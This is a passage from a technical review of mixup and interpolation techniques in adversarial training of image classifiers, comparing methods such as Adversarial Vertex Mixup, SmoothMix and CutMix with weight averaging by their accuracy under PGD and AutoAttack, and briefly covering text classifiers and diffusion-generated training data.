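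They attribute the loss of robustness to the fact that IAT attacks the pictures before blending them. The blend of two attacked pictures equals the clean blend plus λδ̂ᵢ + (1 − λ)δ̂ⱼ, and this combined change is generally not the most harmful one for the blend. In the two-pixel example, it used only 3.2 of the 8 available units in one pixel. Their remedy, Robust Mixup, blends the clean pictures first and then attacks the result.

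Their own ablation gives little support to this explanation. They compared attacking before and after blending, using a stronger training attack that changes both the image and its code in a generative model. Attacking after blending gave 53.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD and attacking before it gave 53.12%, but under AutoAttack the accuracies were 47.58% and 47.59%, respectively. They also set the blending parameter α to 0.1, which makes most blends almost identical to one of the two images, so the order can hardly matter. Repeating the comparison at α = 1, as in the original IAT experiments, would be a much better test.

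## Training on points between clean and adversarial examples

Interpolated Adversarial Training attacks two images separately and then blends them, so the blend is seldom as harmful to the model as it could be. Other methods use the attack to decide where the blended training point lies. Their results vary. One defence's reported accuracy under attack was 68.7%, but other researchers measured 36.45% when they re-tested it. Another method produced a modest gain in robustness, which a mathematical proof supports.

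### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, blend each picture with an exaggerated version of its own adversarial example. PGD first finds a harmful change δ within the budget. The method then multiplies this change by a factor γ of at least 1, which gives a point called the adversarial vertex:

x_av = x + γδ

The network trains on a random point between the picture and the vertex:

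x̂ = αx + (1 − α)x_av, with label ŷ = αφ(y, λ₁) + (1 − α)φ(y, λ₂)

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The function φ(y, λ) gives the true class a probability of λ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The method does not blend in a second picture.

For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. The dataset has ten classes, so the vertex's label is 0.1 for every class. The table applies these settings to the earlier two-pixel cat image, which an attack changes from (200, 40) to (208, 32).

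| α | Training picture | Size of the change | Probability of "cat" in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (200, 40) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (204, 36) | δ/2 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | (208, 32) | δ | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | (212, 28) | 3δ/2 | 0.325 |
| 0 | (216, 24) | 2δ | 0.1 |

Half of the training points lie beyond the adversarial example that PGD found. At that example, the label gives "cat" a probability of 55%, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses 100%.

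Lee and colleagues justify the softer labels with a linear model. One feature follows the label closely, and d others follow it weakly. Because the training set is small, c of the weak features happen to look as reliable as the strong one. The classifier's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and a low variance of its score stands for good robustness on new data. Minimising that variance on the training sample pushes the weights of the other d − c weak features to about zero. On the true distribution, the best weight for each of them is

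c / (cd + 2c + 1)

With d = 10 and c = 2, this is 0.08 each, or 0.64 for all eight. Training to the end would discard features that should have most of the weight. The argument supports stopping short of full confidence, but not placing training points outside the budget.

The ablation gives a better reason for placing the vertex beyond the PGD example. With γ = 1, the vertex is the PGD example itself, so the network is trained to make an uncertain prediction at the point an attacker would reach. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 7.4% in this setting. Doubling γ with the same labels raised it to 53.2%, and keeping γ = 1 but raising λ₂ to 0.5 gave 42.5%.

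### How the gain depends on the attack

Lee and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training alone and with adversarial training plus label smoothing, which set the true class's target probability to 0.8. They attacked wide 34-layer networks at ε = 8 with two versions of 20-step PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using a margin loss.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
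|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.9% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | With label smoothing | 87.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 93.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 61.3% | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | With label smoothing | 62.1% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 74.8% | 38.5% | 23.5% |

The gains in robustness depend on the attack, unlike the gains in clean accuracy, which were 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on CIFAR-100. When the attack used a different loss, the lead in robustness over adversarial training fell from 11.9 points to 6.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.3 to 0.5 on CIFAR-100, where simple label smoothing did better.

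Lee and colleagues noticed this and warned that the method may not withstand attacks other than the one used in training. They suspected that interpolation fits a network closely to the kind of data it was trained on. To test this, they trained an ordinary Mixup network on pictures with added Gaussian noise. It classified 94.9% of noisy test pictures correctly but only 92.6% of clean ones.

They still concluded that the robustness was real, because adversarial examples transferred from other networks did less damage than white-box attacks. Accuracy was 68.5% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network, for instance, compared with 58.2% under white-box PGD. This rules out one sign of gradient masking, but a weak white-box attack can also do more damage than transferred examples.

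The size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper reports two different accuracies under ten-step PGD, 62.7% in the main results and 53.2% in the ablation, with what appear to be the same settings. It does not explain the difference.

Lee and colleagues got their highest figures by combining the method with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that uses the relations between images in a batch to create adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 81.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD with cross-entropy and 69.5% with the margin loss. Its accuracy was also very sensitive to the labels, falling from 82.3% to 57.7% under 20-step PGD when λ₂ was lowered from 0.7 to 0.3.

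With γ = 2, one version of the combination correctly classified 95.2% of clean pictures, 95.9% under FGSM and 52.9% under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was higher under FGSM than on clean pictures, so FGSM made some pictures easier to classify. The FGSM figure therefore overstates robust accuracy, which cannot exceed clean accuracy because the ε-ball includes the unaltered picture.

### Adversarial Interpolation Training under AutoAttack

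Adversarial Interpolation Training, which Zhang and Xu proposed in 2020, perturbs one picture towards a different picture and interpolates their labels. Zhang and Xu released a trained CIFAR-10 network with their *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"* and reported 68.7% accuracy under attack.

Croce and Hein tested this defence and Feature Scatter with AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8. The original claim for Feature Scatter was 60.6%. The table shows the results for each part of the test, with Mądry and colleagues' method for comparison. The untargeted attack with the DLR loss was a separate experiment, not part of AutoAttack.

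| Attack | Adversarial training | Feature Scatter | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 89.98% | 90.25% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 64.42% | 71.40% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 53.10% | 59.12% | 66.88% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 46.03% | 48.96% | 49.40% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 37.29% | 37.54% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 38.48% | 38.99% |
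| AutoAttack, all four combined | 44.04% | 36.64% | 36.45% |

Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation Training is 32 points lower than claimed and 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary adversarial training. The method is still more robust than standard training. Its clean accuracy is 3.1 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, so it trades robustness for clean accuracy.

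The separate results also show why the original figure was so high. With the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps of Auto-PGD found fewer adversarial examples than the gradient-free Square Attack. A gradient attack should normally find many more, as it did against ordinary adversarial training. Its failure to do so here is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found other signs in the same defence.

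Changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered apparent accuracy by 22 points, and targeting one wrong class at a time lowered it by another 12. On the adversarially trained network, targeting single classes changed accuracy by less than two points. Soft labels could explain this pattern, since they can make untargeted attacks less effective, but Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

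They did not test Adversarial Vertex Mixup either, but their results make its figures harder to trust. The strongest white-box attack that Lee and colleagues ran on the basic version of the method was untargeted. Against Adversarial Interpolation Training, an untargeted attack with the DLR loss still left accuracy 13 points above the AutoAttack result. The 53.6% for Adversarial Vertex Mixup on CIFAR-10 is therefore an upper limit, and a targeted attack on that network would show how far the true value is below it. Feature Scatter's fall to 36.64% also casts doubt on the 69.5% for the combined method.

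### Attacking through the blend

Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, made the blend part of the attack. Their training program picks two pictures and a weight λ, gives each picture its own change, and forms

x̃ = λ(x₁ + δ₁) + (1 − λ)(x₂ + δ₂), with label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

PGD then adjusts both changes, each within ±ε per pixel, to push the network's output on x̃ as far as possible from ỹ, using gradients computed through the blending step. In Interpolated Adversarial Training, the separate attacks on the cat and the dog partly cancelled. Here, PGD chooses both changes to attack the same blend, so it can move every pixel of (170, 100) by the full 8.

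For a fixed λ, perturbing the two images separately before blending them lets the attack search the same region as blending first and attacking afterwards, although Bunk and colleagues argue that the region is larger. The combined change λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂ is a weighted average of two numbers between −ε and ε, so it also lies between −ε and ε, and setting δ₁ = δ₂ can produce any change in that range. The two procedures can still differ in their random starting points and in how PGD moves.

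The attack gains real freedom when it also chooses λ. Bunk and colleagues write

λ = κ + (1 − κ)s(g), with κ = 0.65

where s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number g into one between 0 and 1. At each PGD step, the program moves g in the direction that increases the loss. The blend can then slide along the line between the two pictures, and its label changes with it, but it never reaches the middle of the line.

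The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for an 18-layer network at ε = 8, measured with a mode of AutoAttack that takes less compute than the standard mode. The standard mode gave almost the same accuracy for the full method, 48.6%.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Blend, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack, then blend | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
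| Attack through the blend, fixed λ | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Attack through the blend, chosen λ | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

The full method was 4.2 points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD and 1.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack, but 3.5 points less accurate on clean examples. Blending before the attack helped under PGD but not under AutoAttack. On a much larger network, the full method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.99% to 52.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.1%. Because only single networks were compared, the 0.65-point gain could come from chance differences in training.

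Even so, these results are much sounder than those for Adversarial Interpolation Training. The lead shrank under stronger attacks but didn't reverse, and Square Attack rarely found an adversarial example that the gradient attacks had missed.

The third row corresponds to Interpolated Adversarial Training without the clean half of its loss. Clean accuracy was slightly lower than with adversarial training alone, both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 (55.7% compared with 56.7%). With these settings, mixing adversarial examples did not improve clean accuracy, which suggests that the original method's gain comes mainly from the clean half of its loss.

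Bunk and colleagues also worried that an attack might move a blend towards one of its two pictures while the label stayed the same. They proposed recomputing the label's weight from the position of the blend:

λ_y = 1 + (p·v)/(v·v), with v = x₂′ − x₁′ and p = x₁′ − x̃

Here x₁′ and x₂′ are the attacked pictures, and the result is clipped to between 0 and 1. The large network scored 52.69% under AutoAttack with this version and 52.64% without it. The paper explains that a perturbation is unlikely to point along the line between two pictures.

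A simpler reason is that the formula, as published, returns λ unchanged, because x̃ = λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′ makes the vector p equal to −(1 − λ)v. Measuring from the clean pictures would correct the weight, but only slightly. An attack at ε = 8 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74 and two CIFAR-10 pictures are typically about 20 apart, so the weight could shift by at most about 0.09.

### SmoothMix and certified robustness

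All the accuracies so far are upper limits on robustness. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar interpolation to classifiers whose robustness has a proven lower limit.

Randomised smoothing turns a network into a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a picture many times and returns the most frequent answer. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, receives that answer, no change with an ℓ2 length below

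R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is called the certified radius, and it holds for every attack because the proof depends only on p and σ.

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%. In practice, evaluators estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% probability. A certificate can therefore be wrong because of unlucky sampling, but not because of gradient masking, since certification doesn't involve running an attack.

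The certified radius grows with p, so robustness depends on how consistently the network classifies an image under noise. Jeong and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers are often far too confident at adversarial points. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the true class received 66.4% of the noisy votes on average. After an attack of ℓ2 length 5, the leading wrong class received 82.0%. When the classifier is this confident in a wrong class close to an image, there is less room for that image's certified radius.

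SmoothMix lowers this confidence during training:

1. Starting from the picture x, the program takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss averaged over noisy copies. It sets no explicit limit on the total change. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it takes four steps of length 1, so the end point x̃ can be up to 4 away.
2. It draws λ uniformly between 0 and ½ and forms the blend (1 − λ)x + λx̃.
3. It gives the blend the label (1 − λ)F̂(x) + λ/C, where F̂(x) is the network's own average prediction for x under noise and C is the number of classes.
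4. It adds noise to the blend and trains on it, alongside ordinary training on noisy pictures.

SmoothMix trains on blends of a clean image and an adversarial example x̃, using only the half of the line nearer the clean image because x̃ sometimes still looks like the original class. The label at x̃ itself would be uniform, as in Adversarial Vertex Mixup on CIFAR-10, which gives each of the ten classes 0.1. If the network gives "cat" 90% under noise, the cat label halfway to x̃ is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

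An optional step replaces x with the first point of the search but keeps the true label, which adds a form of one-step adversarial training. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above r. The average radius counts misclassified images as having a radius of zero. "Consistency", the best earlier method in the comparison, penalises predictions that vary with the noise.

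| Training | Average radius | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| Consistency | 0.720 | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| SmoothMix with one-step examples | 0.737 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% |

SmoothMix raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 12.5 points compared with noise alone, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. This is the clearest evidence that interpolation towards adversarial examples can make a classifier more robust. SmoothMix's advantage over Consistency, the best earlier method, is much smaller. It achieved a higher average radius only with the one-step examples, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and Consistency still did better at radius 0.5.

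The last column allows a rough comparison with the attacks above. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a certificate of 1.75 covers the whole ℓ∞ ball at the usual budget. At least 19.8% of test pictures are therefore safe from every attack within that budget, apart from the small sampling risk. For Mądry and colleagues' network, AutoAttack gives an upper limit of 44.04% on robust accuracy at the same budget, and clean accuracy is about 25 points higher than the certified network's. Certification thus comes with a large loss of accuracy, and each certificate needs 100,000 runs of the network.

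### Interpolation in text classifiers

Words cannot be averaged like pixels, so mixing methods for text blend the numerical representations that a network computes from the words. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) combined such mixing with adversarial examples, including blends of clean texts with adversarial ones. It fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa to classify film reviews and news articles, and used two attacks, one of which, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms.

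Mixing alone often improved accuracy under attack. Combining mixing with adversarial examples beat either technique alone in every comparison on the two film-review datasets, and it avoided the significant loss of clean accuracy that adversarial examples alone caused. The PWWS attack also had to change more of the text. For one RoBERTa model trained with the combination, it changed 59.7% of the words, compared with 37.5% for the ordinary model.

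A text with three fifths of its words replaced may no longer mean the same thing, so the higher rate suggests a real obstacle for this attack. But PWWS chooses its substitutions by a heuristic search and can miss a smaller set that would also fool the model, so the rates may overstate how many words need to be changed.

*Adapters Mixup* (2024) describes blending clean and adversarial texts as a range between training only on clean examples and training only on adversarial ones. The paper then mixes adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a pre-trained network, instead of mixing the examples themselves.

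## Image mixing as a regulariser within adversarial training

Mixing might reduce overfitting in adversarial training. If training goes on too long, accuracy under attack falls on new pictures while it keeps rising on the training pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. They found that Mixup reduced it but worked no better than stopping the training early. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that mixing helps when combined with averaging the network's weights during training. In both studies the robustness comes from adversarial training with PGD, and mixing only reduces the overfitting. The gain is about three percentage points on CIFAR-10, far less than Mixup's gains under FGSM, but it holds under AutoAttack.

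### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and measured test accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. This robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

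They measured robust overfitting as the best robust test accuracy at any point in training minus the average over the last five passes. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget (0–255 scale) | Best | Final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

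The ImageNet result is the least precise because accuracy varied by about nine points over the last passes. Standard training rarely shows such a decline, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on new images. Networks trained on FGSM examples can instead suffer catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack exposes even on the training images.

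Using a larger network does not solve the problem. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, its best accuracy rose to 58.2% and its final accuracy to 51.2%, which still left a gap of seven points.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. With 1,000 images held out from the training set, an 18-layer network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% obtained by choosing the best point on the test set.

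Early stopping also changes how to read comparisons between defences. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a published accuracy of 56.6% under PGD. Plain adversarial training matched this with early stopping, and TRADES fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. A method that only slows overfitting can therefore look much better than a baseline trained for too long, so a fair test of mixing needs an early-stopped baseline.

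### Mixup and Cutout against early stopping

Rice and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, ten PGD steps and a budget of 8. They compared Mixup with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of a single picture and leaves its label unchanged. They tried a range of settings for each method and reported the best, α = 1.4 for Mixup and a 14-pixel square for Cutout. They also tried adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures, using labels assigned by an ordinary classifier.

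| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 76.7% |
| Extra pictures | 59.8% | 52.9% | 77.0% |

Mixup's best robust accuracy was only 0.4 points above that of early stopping, and by the end of training it was less accurate than early stopping on both clean and adversarial images. Weak mixing did not prevent overfitting, while strong mixing made it hard for the network to fit even the training data.

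The 2.8-point gap between Mixup's best and final accuracy may overstate its decline, because accuracy fluctuated considerably between epochs and the peak of a fluctuating curve is above its average even if the curve is not falling. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy under Mixup improved steadily over training. Mixup seems to have reduced robust overfitting without producing a more robust network.

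Only the extra pictures clearly beat early stopping, and they did so only in combination with it.

### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that mixing had failed because nobody was exploiting the stable accuracy it produces late in training. Their program keeps a second set of weights θ′, which it updates after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the current set of weights and τ is 0.999. The averaged weights do not affect training, but the finished classifier uses them. With this value of τ, half of the average comes from the latest 693 updates, or about seven passes through CIFAR-10.

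The training procedure mixes the images first and then attacks the result with ten PGD steps, the opposite order from Interpolated Adversarial Training. Rebuffi and colleagues found this order significantly better, because mixing after the attack destroys much of the perturbation. The loss combines cross-entropy on the mixed image with the TRADES penalty.

They trained two networks per setting, stopped each early and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on held-out images. To test it, they combined two forms of Auto-PGD, each with five restarts, and a 200-step attack that targets different wrong classes with ten restarts. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8 for WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network. "Padding and cropping", the usual baseline, shifts each image by up to four pixels.

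| Change to the training pictures | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | – | 55.62% |
| CutMix | About 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix was about a point worse than padding and cropping, which agrees with the earlier failures. With averaging, it was 3.06 points better. Mixup's best accuracy without averaging was also well below the baseline's, and its gain with averaging was small, at 0.91 points in the main comparison or 1.18 in the table.

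Cutout was in the stronger group with CutMix and two other methods that cover or replace parts of a picture. It gained less from averaging than CutMix did, because networks trained with it still showed robust overfitting. Cutout uses no second picture or mixed label, so some of the benefit of patch methods does not require mixing. Ordinary shifts from padding and cropping matter more than any of these methods. With averaging, they added 4.7 points to a network trained on unchanged pictures.

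For their main result, Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights instead of 36 million. With CutMix, it reached 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.25% on clean images. The previous best model without extra data, from Gowal and colleagues, used the same architecture and scored 57.20% and 85.29%. Robustness therefore improved without a loss of clean accuracy.

CutMix also helped on other tasks, though sometimes less. It raised robust accuracy from 30.62% to 33.24% on CIFAR-100 with the large network and from 21.83% to 23.83% on Tiny-ImageNet with the smaller one. On SVHN the gain was only half a percentage point. Its house-number images often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous. Against ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255 on CIFAR-10, the smaller network's robust accuracy rose from 72.56% to 76.12%.

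### Why averaging helps

Rebuffi and colleagues base their explanation on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Suppose three versions of a network see an attacked image of a cat, give "cat" probabilities of 45%, 60% and 70%, and assign the rest to "dog". The first version is wrong, but the average of 58% gives the right answer. An ensemble helps if its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

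Rebuffi and colleagues checked whether snapshots of the weights from one CIFAR-10 training run had similar robust accuracy but made different errors. Snapshots taken after 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000 updates had robust accuracies of 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions, but they give the same result if the network's output changes linearly with its weights over the range of the snapshots. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks come close enough to this.

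Robust overfitting weakens the ensemble by adding worse and worse members. Among the values of τ tested, CutMix did best at the highest, 0.999, while padding and cropping did best at 0.9925, where half of the average comes from the latest 92 updates. This supports the explanation, but it also means the main comparison put the baseline at a disadvantage by using 0.999 for every method. Part of the 3.06-point gain may come from that choice.

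Another result fits the account less well. The network trained on unchanged pictures presumably overfitted the most, yet it gained 7.5 points from averaging, compared with five for the network trained with CutMix. Something besides reduced overfitting must therefore affect how much averaging helps.

Rebuffi and colleagues also compared ensembles of two separately trained networks. Two CutMix networks together scored 56.35%, 3.82 points above a single one, while two networks trained with padding and cropping scored 55.69%, a reported gain of 1.25 points. They took the difference as evidence that CutMix produces more varied networks. But the single padding-and-cropping network has the accuracy listed for averaged weights, while the single CutMix network seems to have no averaging. Against a baseline without averaging, the padding-and-cropping gain would be about two points.

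### Why patches work better than blends

Mixup did best at α = 0.2, where most blends are nearly identical to one of the original pictures. At α = 1.4, the value Rice and colleagues preferred, its accuracy with averaging was only 53.75%. CutMix did best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel picture, which replace up to 39% of the image. The amount of change to the training picture therefore can't explain why Mixup does worse than CutMix.

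Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys low-level features such as edges and textures, while pasting a patch keeps them intact inside each region. They support this with tests of individual image operations. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by five to seven points relative to the typical operation, and reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it by up to four. The evidence is indirect, because inverting a picture leaves its edges in place and none of these operations resembles blending two pictures.

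### Why this gain survives strong attacks

Mixup alone never searches for a harmful perturbation, so it can leave a network sensitive in directions where the training data hardly vary. When training also includes PGD, the attack searches for a harmful perturbation of every mixed image, and training penalises its effect in any direction. Mixing only gives the attack more varied starting points. This improves how well the robustness learned on training images carries over to new ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a stronger attack at test time to remove the improvement.

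Tests for gradient masking support this reading. Rebuffi and colleagues ran the parts of AutoAttack in sequence on the large CutMix network. Accuracy was 62.65% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 60.07% after the targeted version. FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack then found no further adversarial examples. For Adversarial Interpolation Training, accuracy fell far more between the first two attacks.

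The remaining checks were also consistent with a sound evaluation. Accuracy fell gradually as the budget grew from 0 to 64, and it levelled off after about 50 attack steps in a test that ran to 1,000. Plots of the loss around two test images were smooth, although two is a very small sample.

### Where mixing hurts

The benefit depends on the size of the network. With ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. All the wide networks improved on both measures. Adversarial training already requires high network capacity, and training on heavily altered images requires even more.

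The clearest evidence against mixing comes from vision transformers, which cut a picture into small tiles and learn which tiles to combine. In standard training they usually need heavy augmentation, meaning strong random changes to the training pictures. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) tested whether transformers also need it in adversarial training. They trained a small transformer, XCiT-N12, on 100 ImageNet classes with all sixteen combinations of four augmentations: Mixup, CutMix, Random Erasing (which is similar to Cutout) and RandAugment, which applies random operations such as rotation and colour changes. The attack was Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 4.

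| Heavy augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.78% | 39.22% |
| Random Erasing | 67.28% | 39.22% |
| Mixup | 61.04% | 38.56% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 62.04% | 38.18% |
| RandAugment | 65.34% | 37.64% |
| All four | 56.64% | 35.38% |

Mixup lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points but clean accuracy by almost six. CutMix alone was not among the seven best combinations, so its robust accuracy was at most 37.62%, the lowest of those seven. By contrast, CutMix ranked first in Rebuffi and colleagues' tests.

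On the full ImageNet dataset, a larger transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 29.36% to 38.78% when Debenedetti and colleagues dropped the heavy augmentation, while its clean accuracy fell by 0.28 points. The 9.42-point robust gain came from removing all the augmentations together, and the smaller experiment suggests that mixing accounts for only part of it. Larger weight decay then raised robust accuracy to 41.78%.

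Their full recipe, which also starts with small attacks and enlarges them over the first ten passes, improved other architectures too. DeiT-S, another transformer, rose from 32.70% to 37.90%. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, reached 44.44% with the light recipe, but its training collapsed with the heavy one. In standard training, the heavy recipe gave higher clean accuracy for all these networks, so the advice for standard training does not carry over to adversarial training.

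Debenedetti and colleagues offer two reasons. Heavy augmentation uses up capacity the network needs to resist attacks, and it makes the short attacks used in large-scale training less effective. The second reason may matter a good deal here, because much of their ImageNet training used a single attack step, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues used ten.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they differ in architecture, dataset, image size and training attack. The transformer experiments varied augmentation, attack schedule and weight decay, but not weight averaging. Weight averaging may not explain the different findings, though, because Gowal and colleagues used it in their earlier record-setting work and still concluded that augmentation beyond padding and cropping did not help.

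### The best results now

Synthetic training images have since raised robust accuracy much more than mixing did. In April 2026, the best accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The network, a WRN-94-16 from a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million synthetic images.

These images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. The diffusion model can train on CIFAR-10 alone, so the method needs no extra real images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared several networks trained this way. The table lists their results alongside those for CutMix, all on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

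| Source | Network | Added synthetic pictures | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | None | 86.22% | 57.50% |
| Huang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Huang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | WRN-70-16 | None | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| Huang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
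| Huang and colleagues, with diffusion features | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

With the same architecture, networks trained on 20 or 50 million synthetic images are about ten points more robust than those trained with CutMix. Other training details differ, but CutMix gained only about three points over padding and cropping. The gap is similar on CIFAR-100, where the best RobustBench entry, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 32.43% for the CutMix network of the same architecture.

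The last row of the table uses the diffusion model in another way, with an extra loss term that pulls the classifier's hidden features for an attacked picture towards those the diffusion model computes for the same picture. This raised the transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4, the same technique brought a ConvNeXt-B network to 56.42%, about nine points above Debenedetti and colleagues' best transformer, although Huang and colleagues began with a strong pre-trained network.

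The leaderboard note for the CIFAR-10 record credits synthetic images and does not mention mixing, but it may not list every augmentation, so the training may still have used mixing. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons vary the amount of data, the architecture and the diffusion features, but none isolates the effect of mixing. The modern results therefore rely on generated data and scale, and do not show whether mixing would still provide any additional benefit.

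An experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues suggests that image mixing adds little to adversarial training when data is plentiful. When they added 500,000 real images from outside CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared. CutMix then lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% and raised the larger one's from 65.88% to 66.56%. With enough data there is less overfitting to correct, and only the larger network had spare capacity to learn from mixed images.

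High scores under AutoAttack still need to be checked with adaptive attacks. MeanSparse, which modifies the record network after training, scored 75.28%, apparently a new record. But RobustBench lists the modified network's best known accuracy as 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. The lower figure comes from an attack that uses a smoother approximation of the modified step to compute gradients.

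Researchers disagree about what makes synthetic images useful. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that better image quality makes adversarial training more efficient, while poor images limit the benefit of scale. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main factor, because synthetic images are also easier to classify than real ones. According to scaling research summarised in the 2025 paper, more data and larger networks may not raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 much beyond about 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

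## Natural shift and worst-case attack as different problems

A natural shift is a change in the test data that no adversary chose, such as noise, blur, fog or a tilted camera. Mixup makes networks more accurate under many such changes, but they still fail under iterative attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Mixup reduced errors on corrupted images by about a fifth, but accuracy under 20-step PGD was 6.7%, slightly lower than with standard training. Some researchers nevertheless see the two kinds of robustness as closely linked, because a network's tolerance of random noise and the distance from its inputs to the nearest adversarial examples often increase together.

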